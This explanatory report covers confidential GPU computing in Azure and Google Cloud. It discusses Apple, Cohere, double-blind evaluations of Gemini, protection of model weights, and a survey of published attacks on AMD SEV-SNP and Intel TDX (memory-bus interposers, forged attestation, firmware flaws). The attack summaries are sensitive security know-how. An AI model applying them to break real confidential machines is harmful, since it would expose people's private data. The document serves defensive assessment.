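At least two companies run services for customers on confidential GPUs in these clouds. Apple handles some AI requests from its devices on Google Cloud, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, rents out models on machines including Azure's. Google DeepMind and two outside evaluators have also tested a proprietary model on Google Cloud without revealing their secrets to each other. Most other named users appear only in launch announcements, where they describe trials or plans. The true number is probably higher, because companies often keep their security arrangements private.

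| Who | Cloud and hardware | What is protected, and from whom | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Google Cloud: Blackwell GPUs, Intel TDX | Users' requests, from Google and Apple's own staff | In use since June 2026, at first as a preview |
| Cohere | Azure: H100, AMD SEV-SNP. Unnamed cloud: H100, Intel TDX | Customers' prompts and answers, from Cohere and the cloud provider | Launched 16 September 2026 |
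| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Google Cloud: H100, Intel TDX | Model weights and test questions, from each other | Pilot announced August 2026 |
| Edgeless Systems | Azure: H100, AMD SEV-SNP | Prompts and weights, from Azure and the service's operator | Built in preview; informal report of a customer in January 2025 |
| Staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute | Azure: H100, AMD SEV-SNP | Stand-ins for a model and test questions, from each other | Trial in 2024 |
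| OpenAI, F5, ServiceNow, Cyborg, RBC | Azure: H100, AMD SEV-SNP | Mostly customers' data, from the cloud provider | Trials or plans in September 2024 |

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple launched it in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, the first time the service would use another company's data centres.

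Apple seems to have extended Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to Google Cloud mainly because of its models. It built the newest ones with Google, using technology behind Google's Gemini models, and runs the most demanding tasks on NVIDIA GPUs. In InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu calls the design an engineering solution to "a business dependency problem". Apple also still runs PCC on its own chips.

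Apple applies the same five requirements in both places:

- **Stateless computation:** PCC uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical barriers protect the data, so users don't depend on staff following a policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** no administrator has a way into a running machine.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the system broadly.
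- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check what software the machines run.

On Google Cloud, Intel TDX protects the VM and NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the Blackwell GPU. Google's Titan security chip helps check that the server started with genuine firmware (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Google's public list had no such machine for other customers in August 2026.

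Apple also goes further than an ordinary confidential VM customer, who normally treats the host's software as hostile and doesn't inspect it. Apple worries that someone controlling the host could still learn about a request indirectly, for example from its timing, so it includes the host's software in the trusted computing base and subjects it to the same rules on access and transparency. Apple and Google developed an open-source host system for this purpose.

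Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. Entries can be added, but they can't be removed or changed without detection, so an attacker who added a tampered server would leave a permanent record. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software evidence must also rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A stolen Intel signing key, for example, shouldn't be enough on its own to make altered software appear genuine. But a second root of trust wouldn't protect against a flaw in the GPU itself, which has to handle the request in plaintext.

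Inside the VM, a separate process reads each incoming request first, because malformed input is a common way to attack a server. PCC frequently replaces the shared software that runs the model, which limits how long an intruder could stay. A second confidential VM holds the keys and accepts no outside input.

### What outsiders can check about Apple's system

Google runs the servers, but Apple decides which software may handle requests. Apple devices trust only PCC software that carries Apple's cryptographic approval, so Google can't substitute its own version. Users still have to trust Apple, which approves the server software and writes the phone software that checks it.

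Apple promises to publish every program that runs on PCC machines so that researchers can check for code that leaks data. It also promises to provide research tools and, through its bug bounty programme, access to live machines in a research mode. The promise to publish covers binaries, the finished programs that computers run, which are harder to read than source code.

Outsiders have found at least one serious flaw in PCC. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for a path traversal bug, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. This is good evidence that researchers can examine PCC's software, but it doesn't show that anyone has examined the machines in Google Cloud. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions PCC machines.

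The service on Google Cloud is already in use. NVIDIA wrote in June 2026 that its GPUs "are now used" for PCC, and on 6 July Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Google servers were powering some of Apple's new features. However, Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so requests from the first weeks may have had less protection than the finished design provides.

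Apple has not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses or how much capacity it has. Sandhu also asks what happens if a government orders Google to hand over data that Apple would have fought to protect. If the design works, Google could hand over only ciphertext. A government could still order Google to help attack the system, but the ledger and the second root of trust would make that harder to do secretly.

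### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere (2026) introduced Model Vault in January as a managed service that gives each customer its own machines. On 16 September it added an encrypted version that runs on confidential GPUs. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) connects the launch to disputes over what data AI companies keep. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models that month after Anthropic changed its data retention policy.

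A company in Cohere's position usually has to ask customers to trust it as well as the cloud. Cohere's *Security Model* excludes all of these parties from prompts and answers:

- Cohere's own operators and support staff
- the cloud provider and anyone who controls its host software
- the Kubernetes system that starts and manages the machines
- the load balancer and the network
- other customers

They can still see each request's model name, timing and amount of data, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. Cohere also says there that it would have no readable prompts to hand over if a court or government demanded them.

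Customers reach the service through a proxy, a program that Cohere supplies and the customer runs on its own system. The proxy sends a prompt only if the usual attestation checks pass. If the hospital from the earlier examples used an AMD machine, the proxy would check the AMD report itself, have NVIDIA's service check the GPU's report, and compare the measurements with Cohere's published list of approved software. It would then encrypt the doctor's prompt with the attested machine's public key and send it.

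On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority examines the evidence and issues a token, which the proxy checks. The hospital therefore relies on two outside verifiers, Intel and NVIDIA, whereas on AMD machines it relies only on NVIDIA's service.

### Does Cohere verify once or at every request?

Kerner found it unclear at launch whether verification happened once, when the machine started, or at every request. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the proxy checks the machine at the start of each session. It sends a new random number every time it fetches a key from an AMD machine, while tokens for Intel machines expire after a few minutes. Every answer comes with a certificate for the machine that produced it.

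The hospital receives the certificate after it has sent its prompt, so the certificate can't prevent a leak. The encryption protects the prompt, because only a machine that passed the check holds the private key that can decrypt it. The hospital can keep the certificates for audits. Cohere also shows a green shield in its web app, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on it, because nothing ties the display to their connection.

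Cohere says it is among the parties customers need not trust. That is true of its staff, but Cohere also writes the server software and publishes the list of approved versions. The list's signature shows that it came from Cohere's release process, and a public log makes secret changes difficult, but neither shows that the approved software is harmless. Cohere says anyone can rebuild the software from its published source code and compare the measurements, so a cautious customer should do this or pay someone to do it.

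### Which clouds Cohere uses

Cohere's AMD machines run on Azure, according to its documentation. The documentation describes checks on Azure's paravisor and virtual TPM, so customers using these machines still have to trust Microsoft's closed-source firmware.

It doesn't name a cloud for the Intel machines, but Google Cloud is the most likely. Cohere's *Supported Models* states that every model runs on one H100 with 80 gigabytes, which matches Google's A3 but not Azure's 94-gigabyte version. Cohere's *Trust Center* also lists Google Cloud as an infrastructure supplier for the company in general. A customer whose rules restrict its choice of cloud would still need to confirm this with Cohere.

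In December 2026, encrypted vaults ran only in the United States, with the European Union and Canada "coming soon". The available models, which suit a single GPU, include Cohere's search and speech recognition models and open models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

Cohere told Kerner at launch that the encrypted version cost no more than the standard one. Its FAQ, written during the beta in August, describes separate pricing, so customers should ask for a current quote.

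### What became of Azure's launch customers

Microsoft named several customers and partners when its H100 machine went on general sale in September 2024. Hande describes the listed workloads as ones that customers had "experimented with" in the preview and were planning to take further. Their own statements are similarly cautious:

| Company | Use | Stage in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Turning speech into text with Whisper | Tested with Microsoft |
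| Edgeless Systems | Serving language models without exposing prompts | Framework built during the preview |
| Cyborg | Searching a company's data by meaning | Tested; preparing a production service |
| ServiceNow, with Opaque Systems | AI on ServiceNow's business platform | Said it could deploy quickly; named no specific service |
| F5 | Training security models on private data | Said it "can" use the machines |
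| RBC, a Canadian bank | Analysing pooled data on its Arxis platform | Looked forward to using the machines |

RBC already used confidential computing in Arxis, so it was adding GPUs to a working system. Other customers, whom Microsoft didn't name, tried detecting unusual behaviour in video and generating images from confidential car designs. A financial institution and its subsidiaries tried analysing billions of transactions together. Su's *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines* presents much the same list as evidence of the machine's "immense potential", which fairly describes a trial but not a production service.

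Only Edgeless Systems shows any public sign of later production use. The server side of its product, Continuum AI, runs the model, and the client side checks the server and encrypts each prompt. The aim, as NVIDIA explains using ChatGPT as an example, is that a user would not have to trust either OpenAI, which supplies the AI code, or Azure, which runs the machines.

In a January 2025 Hacker News discussion, a developer wrote that their company used a confidential GPU on Azure, managed by Edgeless, and connected to it from an AWS Nitro system. This single informal comment doesn't establish how many customers Edgeless had or whether the arrangement lasted.

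The arrangement makes sense for a company that already keeps its data on AWS. Its AWS enclave can decrypt a user's message, check the evidence from the GPU machine on Azure and re-encrypt the message for that machine. The makers of Maple, a private AI chat app, say in a social media post that they use a similar split. They run the app in Nitro Enclaves and send language-model work to outside companies with confidential NVIDIA GPUs, but they don't name Azure. The two accounts may come from the same company. No solid source shows how common this split is.

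### Testing a model without either side revealing its secrets

People who work on AI governance have a different use for these machines, which is to protect both sides when an outsider evaluates an AI company's model. The company doesn't want to share its model weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to share its test questions, because a model that has trained on them will score too well. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs to protect both sides and that current methods protect evaluators especially poorly.

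Evaluators have good reason to worry about leaked questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked test data for about half of 31 models. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's normal interface can rely only on the company's promise not to keep them, and even an honest company can accidentally include them in training data.

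In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a solution with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test, which ran on a confidential H100 at Azure. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions, so neither side risked a real secret. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

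The first test with real secrets came two years later, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced it on 27 August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one of Google Cloud's confidential A3 machines, using safety questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

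The test used PySyft, OpenMined's software for computing on data that its owners don't share. The basic procedure is:

1. One side starts the confidential machine and pays for it. The only extra power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
2. Both sides check the machine's attestation evidence.
3. If necessary, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
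4. The company uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code, over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The machine runs nothing until both have approved it.
6. The machine sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should receive them.

In the first test, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

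### How far the evaluators still had to trust Google

The fifth step is difficult when the code is secret too. Google didn't want to reveal exactly how Gemini works, but hidden code could copy AVERI's questions to a place where Google could read them. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code that use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the machine.

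Google couldn't do this fully for Gemini because rewriting its proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some code went uninspected. AVERI knew and accepted this.

Google also owned the model, operated the cloud, supplied the machine's operating system and ran the service that checked the attestation evidence. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that subverting a confidential machine normally requires the cloud provider and the chip maker to work together. That argument is weaker here, because the evaluators relied on Google to confirm that the machine was genuine. They also couldn't rebuild the operating system and compare measurements, because each build uses private signing keys.

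The test still has some value, because Google would have had to deliberately misuse its own code or verification service to read the questions. With an ordinary interface, Google receives the questions in plaintext and they can leak by accident. Using Intel Trust Authority as the verifier would remove one of Google's roles. Running the test on Azure would remove more, but Google would then have to trust the hardware to keep its weights from Microsoft.

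The pilot is evidence that companies and evaluators can agree on such a process, which is useful because the human side has been slower than the technical side. It is weaker evidence about performance, because its report repeats NVIDIA's 2023 estimate of less than 5% overhead and gives no measurement for Gemini.

Model size is the next obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a machine with one GPU, but the largest models need many, and neither Azure nor Google had a multi-GPU confidential machine on general sale in early December 2026. Some proposals would also use the chips to verify how a company trained a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that training involves so many GPUs that auditors might learn little from one chip's evidence.

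Other projects are still at the planning or research stage. NIST, the US standards agency, has agreed to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers compared confidential computing with other ways to verify AI systems, such as repeating a computation to check its result.

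### Protecting weights on rented hardware

An AI company that rents GPUs also has to protect its model weights from the owner of the machines. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* lists the theft of weights among the main threats to AI systems. It also describes a research programme on defences run by the government's technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

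The usual defence is to encrypt the weights and release the key only after attestation. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's developer signs the software that will run the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The operator of the machines and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the expected measurements.

The need extends beyond large AI companies. Anthropic notes in its paper on confidential inference that an organisation fine-tuning a model on its own data may count as the model's owner. A hospital that trains a model on patient records therefore has weights to protect, and they may be small enough to run on the machines already on sale.

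There is little public evidence that anyone uses the design to protect leading models from a cloud provider. The Gemini test involved valuable weights, but they stayed in Google's own cloud and the hardware hid them from the evaluators. Apple's stated aim on Google Cloud is to protect users' requests, and Google helped to build the models. Cohere promises to protect customers' prompts and answers but makes no such promise about weights. Anthropic has published a design but has not announced a service based on it.

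Developers of the largest models face the same size limit as the evaluators, at least until Azure or Google sells machines with NVIDIA's bare-metal mode.

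## How can the protection fail?

Confidential GPU computing can fail if someone breaks the hardware or if nobody checks that it is working. Researchers broke parts of AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX at least nine times between autumn 2025 and November 2026, sometimes with equipment costing under $200. None of these attacks broke the GPU's own protection, but they still matter to GPU customers because the VM handles every prompt before the GPU does and fetches the GPU's attestation report.

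### What the chip makers leave out

AMD never promised to stop every attack. Asad and colleagues describe several things that SEV-SNP leaves out:

- **Denial of service:** the hypervisor can starve a VM of processor time or refuse to run it, so customers need spare machines.
- **Many side channels:** the VM shares caches and other circuits with the host, which can learn something from timing without reading any data.
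- **Faults in the customer's own software:** an attacker can exploit a buggy program with malicious input, as on any other server.
- **Invasive physical attacks:** these include probing the memory connections and disturbing the chip's voltage.

TDXRay, a study of side channels, traced which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine was using, down to a cache line, the block of data that a processor fetches at once. If the hospital's program looks up a diagnosis in a table, the location it reads could reveal the diagnosis. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD calls such techniques known and out of scope for its own chips. It recommends constant-time code, which behaves the same way whatever the data. Writing such code is practical for a short encryption routine but much harder for a whole language-model server.

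AMD treats some side channels as vulnerabilities. *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, describes how privileged software on the host can recover a confidential VM's data from traces left in the processor's cache, and AMD assigned the flaw a vulnerability number.

Intel also excludes attacks with physical devices on the memory bus. NVIDIA has no comparable list of exclusions on its product page. It says that confidential computing doesn't by itself certify a workload, and it tells customers to review their whole design with their security and privacy teams.

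### Cheap devices on the memory bus

An interposer, the device placed under a memory module, can disturb the module's traffic as well as record it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up. They built theirs for less than $1,000, and other researchers have spent even less:

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Autumn 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
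| Cost of equipment | $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Redirects memory accesses | Records encrypted traffic | Discards writes |
| What it affects | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

All three attacks also require control of the host's software.

Battering RAM's device behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes a start-up check that AMD added to stop an earlier attack. Later it redirects protected addresses, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). No software or firmware update can fix this, according to SecurityWeek, and both vendors replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. The attack doesn't work on the DDR5 memory in Azure's and Google's confidential GPU machines.

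TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory. The processors it targets always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false TDX reports.

Researchers recovered a signing key from software inside a confidential VM on AMD's newest processors. Those processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext in memory but doesn't stop an attacker with equipment connected to the memory bus.

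Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, including the one in Google's A3. Intel kept the attack out of scope. AMD planned no fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the weakness will probably last as long as the servers do. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

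DDRop uses a device that discards writes to the server's memory. The old value stays in memory, and the processor later decrypts it without detecting that it is out of date. AMD's guarantee that a VM reads either the last value it wrote or an error therefore doesn't hold against someone with this device.

The attacker needs one brief visit to install the board and can do the rest in software, according to De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*. The results on TDX depend on its mode:

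- In the default mode, called logical integrity, the researchers read another VM's private memory.
- The optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, prevents tampering with other customers' VMs.
- In both modes, they could start a hostile VM and get a valid report that identified it as a trusted one.

*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes DDRop as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing.

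AMD sometimes patches flaws that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes one that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD supplied firmware updates as an extra layer of defence.

### Why one leaked key matters elsewhere

A verifier usually checks that a report comes from a genuine processor, but not which one. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from an Intel server they own can therefore forge a report that an ordinary computer is a protected VM running the hospital's approved image. If they can also divert the hospital's connection to that computer, the hospital's key server will send it the disk key. The attacker doesn't need access to the cloud where the hospital's real VM runs.

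Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure with GPU workloads by attacking applications built on dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers under TDX. They combined a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, and the applications passed both checks while running with no protection.

Putting a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU report doesn't help if the attacker can sign the CPU report too.

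Diverting a connection may also be easier than customers expect. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, the method behind Google's Prompt Encryption SDKs. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection. With all seven, a client could verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data for a malicious one.

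The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. SC Media doesn't mention Google, so customers should ask Google whether its SDKs resist this attack.

A stricter verifier would accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings, or at least check which cloud a machine belongs to. Some blockchain projects were adopting both methods after TEE.fail. Apple's public ledger of its Google Cloud hardware serves a similar purpose. Most cloud customers can't build a list of trusted processors, because they don't know which server they will get. The provider would have to publish one or supply signed evidence that it owns the machine.

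### Who can reach the server?

In a hyperscaler's data centre, DDRop would require access to the right rack and control of the host's software. A technician may have the access and a hypervisor administrator the control, so an insider attack would probably need both people. They would also have to find the server running the hospital's VM among many thousands. These obstacles make an attack by one dishonest employee unlikely, but they don't protect against the company itself, which controls the building and the software.

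De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. Guards and cameras do little against either.

At a small provider, the same few people may administer the hypervisor and replace faulty memory modules. The provider may also rent space in a building where other companies' staff work nearby. Its hardware can be identical to Azure's and produce equally valid attestation reports, because these reports don't normally cover physical security. A customer would have to check that through audits and contracts.

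A hostile host owns the server and can spend months attacking it in private. This is a realistic danger on networks that let anyone join if their machine passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, which is part of the Ethereum blockchain system and handles millions of dollars a month, and showed that a malicious operator could extract the network's secrets and profit from seeing users' transactions early. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, but these networks use the hardware to avoid trusting the operator. A confidential GPU from an anonymous seller therefore offers much weaker protection than the same model at a large cloud provider.

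### Attacks that need only software

Attacks from the host's software are a more serious failure for the vendors, because SEV-SNP is supposed to stop a hostile hypervisor. They also need no visit to the building. Most of those published in 2026 targeted AMD:

| Attack | Published | What a hostile host could do | Processors | AMD's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | Corrupt a running program in the VM | Milan, Genoa, Turin | Released fixes |
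| Fabricked | April | Read and change memory, forge reports | Milan, Genoa, Turin | Released fixes |
| BreakFAST | May | Forge reports, turn on debug mode | Confirmed on Genoa and Turin | Accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
| BadFuse | May | Forge reports for any firmware version | Milan | Saw no need for action |

Azure's confidential H100 machine uses Genoa. Google's G4 uses Turin, but with the older SEV. AMD lists SEV as unaffected by Fabricked, but SEV never had the protection that the attack disables, the ownership table.

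StackWarp affects a VM that shares a processor core with a thread the attacker controls. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates it low on one version of the standard severity scale and medium on another.

The other attacks give the host more power. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, exploited the circuits that carry data between parts of an AMD processor. When the server starts, the Secure Processor writes SEV-SNP's ownership table to memory. The researchers used malicious start-up firmware to misdirect those writes, so the table never took effect even though SEV-SNP appeared to be on. AMD doesn't count that firmware as trusted, so its design should have detected this.

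The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the fixes for its main server processors to November and December 2025, several months before publication.

The fixes didn't end this kind of attack. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that the host could make the Secure Processor change protected settings on its behalf, and both of the paper's attacks succeeded every time. AMD (2026) recommended firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another way to misdirect the Secure Processor's memory traffic, which again left the protections off and let the host read memory or forge reports. Customers may therefore still be exposed after installing the latest patch.

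The BadFuse attack undermines the versioned signing keys that stop old firmware from passing for new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, ran their own code on a Milan processor's Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then extracted the root secret from which the chip derives every version of its signing key, which let them forge a report for any firmware version.

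AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That answer is weak because the versioned keys exist to limit the damage when old firmware turns out to be flawed. Neither Azure's H100 machine nor Google's G4 uses Milan, but a customer expecting a Genoa machine should still configure the verifier to reject reports from Milan.

The long list of AMD attacks doesn't prove that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues first considered attacking Intel too, but found the analysis infeasible because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They could analyze AMD's design using its documentation and published code.

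### What has anyone checked inside NVIDIA's firmware?

The same caution applies even more to NVIDIA's firmware, which is mostly closed. The study by Gu and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent public review, but it does not explain SEC2's start-up or the 1,042 readable register positions.

The researchers lacked source code for most of the firmware, so they could spot suspicious behaviour at the GPU's interfaces but couldn't rule out a hidden fault inside. No independent audit of the complete firmware appears to have been published.

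Such an audit might find flaws like those found in AMD's firmware. According to Shen and Qin, AMD and Google reviewed the firmware of AMD's Secure Processor and found several vulnerabilities. After AMD published part of that firmware in 2023, an outside researcher found more, including typing errors and missing checks on input. NVIDIA's confidential mode may therefore have few known flaws partly because outsiders can see so little of it.

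### Failures without an attacker

A confidential machine runs normally even if nobody has verified it, for example because an engineer set the H100's "ready" flag by hand. A hospital using it would notice nothing until it had to prove that its data had been protected. A key server that releases keys only after attestation prevents this, provided that it also checks that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine.

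If a provider doesn't publish reference values for its closed virtual firmware, the hospital can't tell whether a changed measurement comes from a security patch or a backdoor. It will probably accept the new value, because rejecting it would stop the service.

Some measurements also omit data the host can influence. Shen and Qin cite BadAML, a 2025 attack that used the hardware-description tables that the host gives the VM. The start-up measurement didn't cover these tables, so a hostile host could use them to insert code into the VM's kernel without changing the measurement.

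Old firmware can also pass a check that ignores the version number, because its signature is still valid, so AMD publishes minimum versions for verifiers to require. On Genoa, the fix for Fabricked requires security-firmware version 0x1C (28 in decimal) or later.

AMD delivers many such fixes to server manufacturers, and the cloud provider then has to install them. If the hospital raises the minimum version it accepts before the provider updates the server, the VM won't get its keys. If it waits, it accepts a machine with a known flaw. The hospital needs to decide in advance who makes that choice and how quickly.

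Finally, the approved program can itself leak data through logs, crash reports or monitoring tools. Chrapek and colleagues note that TDX doesn't encrypt the VM's file system automatically, so customers must set up disk encryption themselves. Without it, a prompt that was protected in memory may end up readable on disk.

### Questions to settle before sending secrets

The hospital should get written answers to these questions before it releases a key or sends a patient record, starting with the first two, because the rest hardly matter without them.

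1. Who checks the CPU and GPU reports, and will the key server refuse to release the key if either check fails?
2. What proves that both reports come from the same machine?
3. Which firmware and microcode versions does the verifier require, and who updates that list after a new security bulletin?
4. Can an independent expert rebuild the software and firmware and get the same measurements? If not, whose word is the hospital accepting?
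5. Who can physically reach the server, and what shows that the processor is really in the provider's building?
6. On an Intel machine, is cryptographic integrity on?
7. Where does the software in the VM write prompts, answers and crash reports, and who can read them?
8. Who can log in, change the approved software or rewrite the rules for releasing keys?
9. If an attestation key leaks, who will tell the hospital, and how quickly can the verifier reject it?
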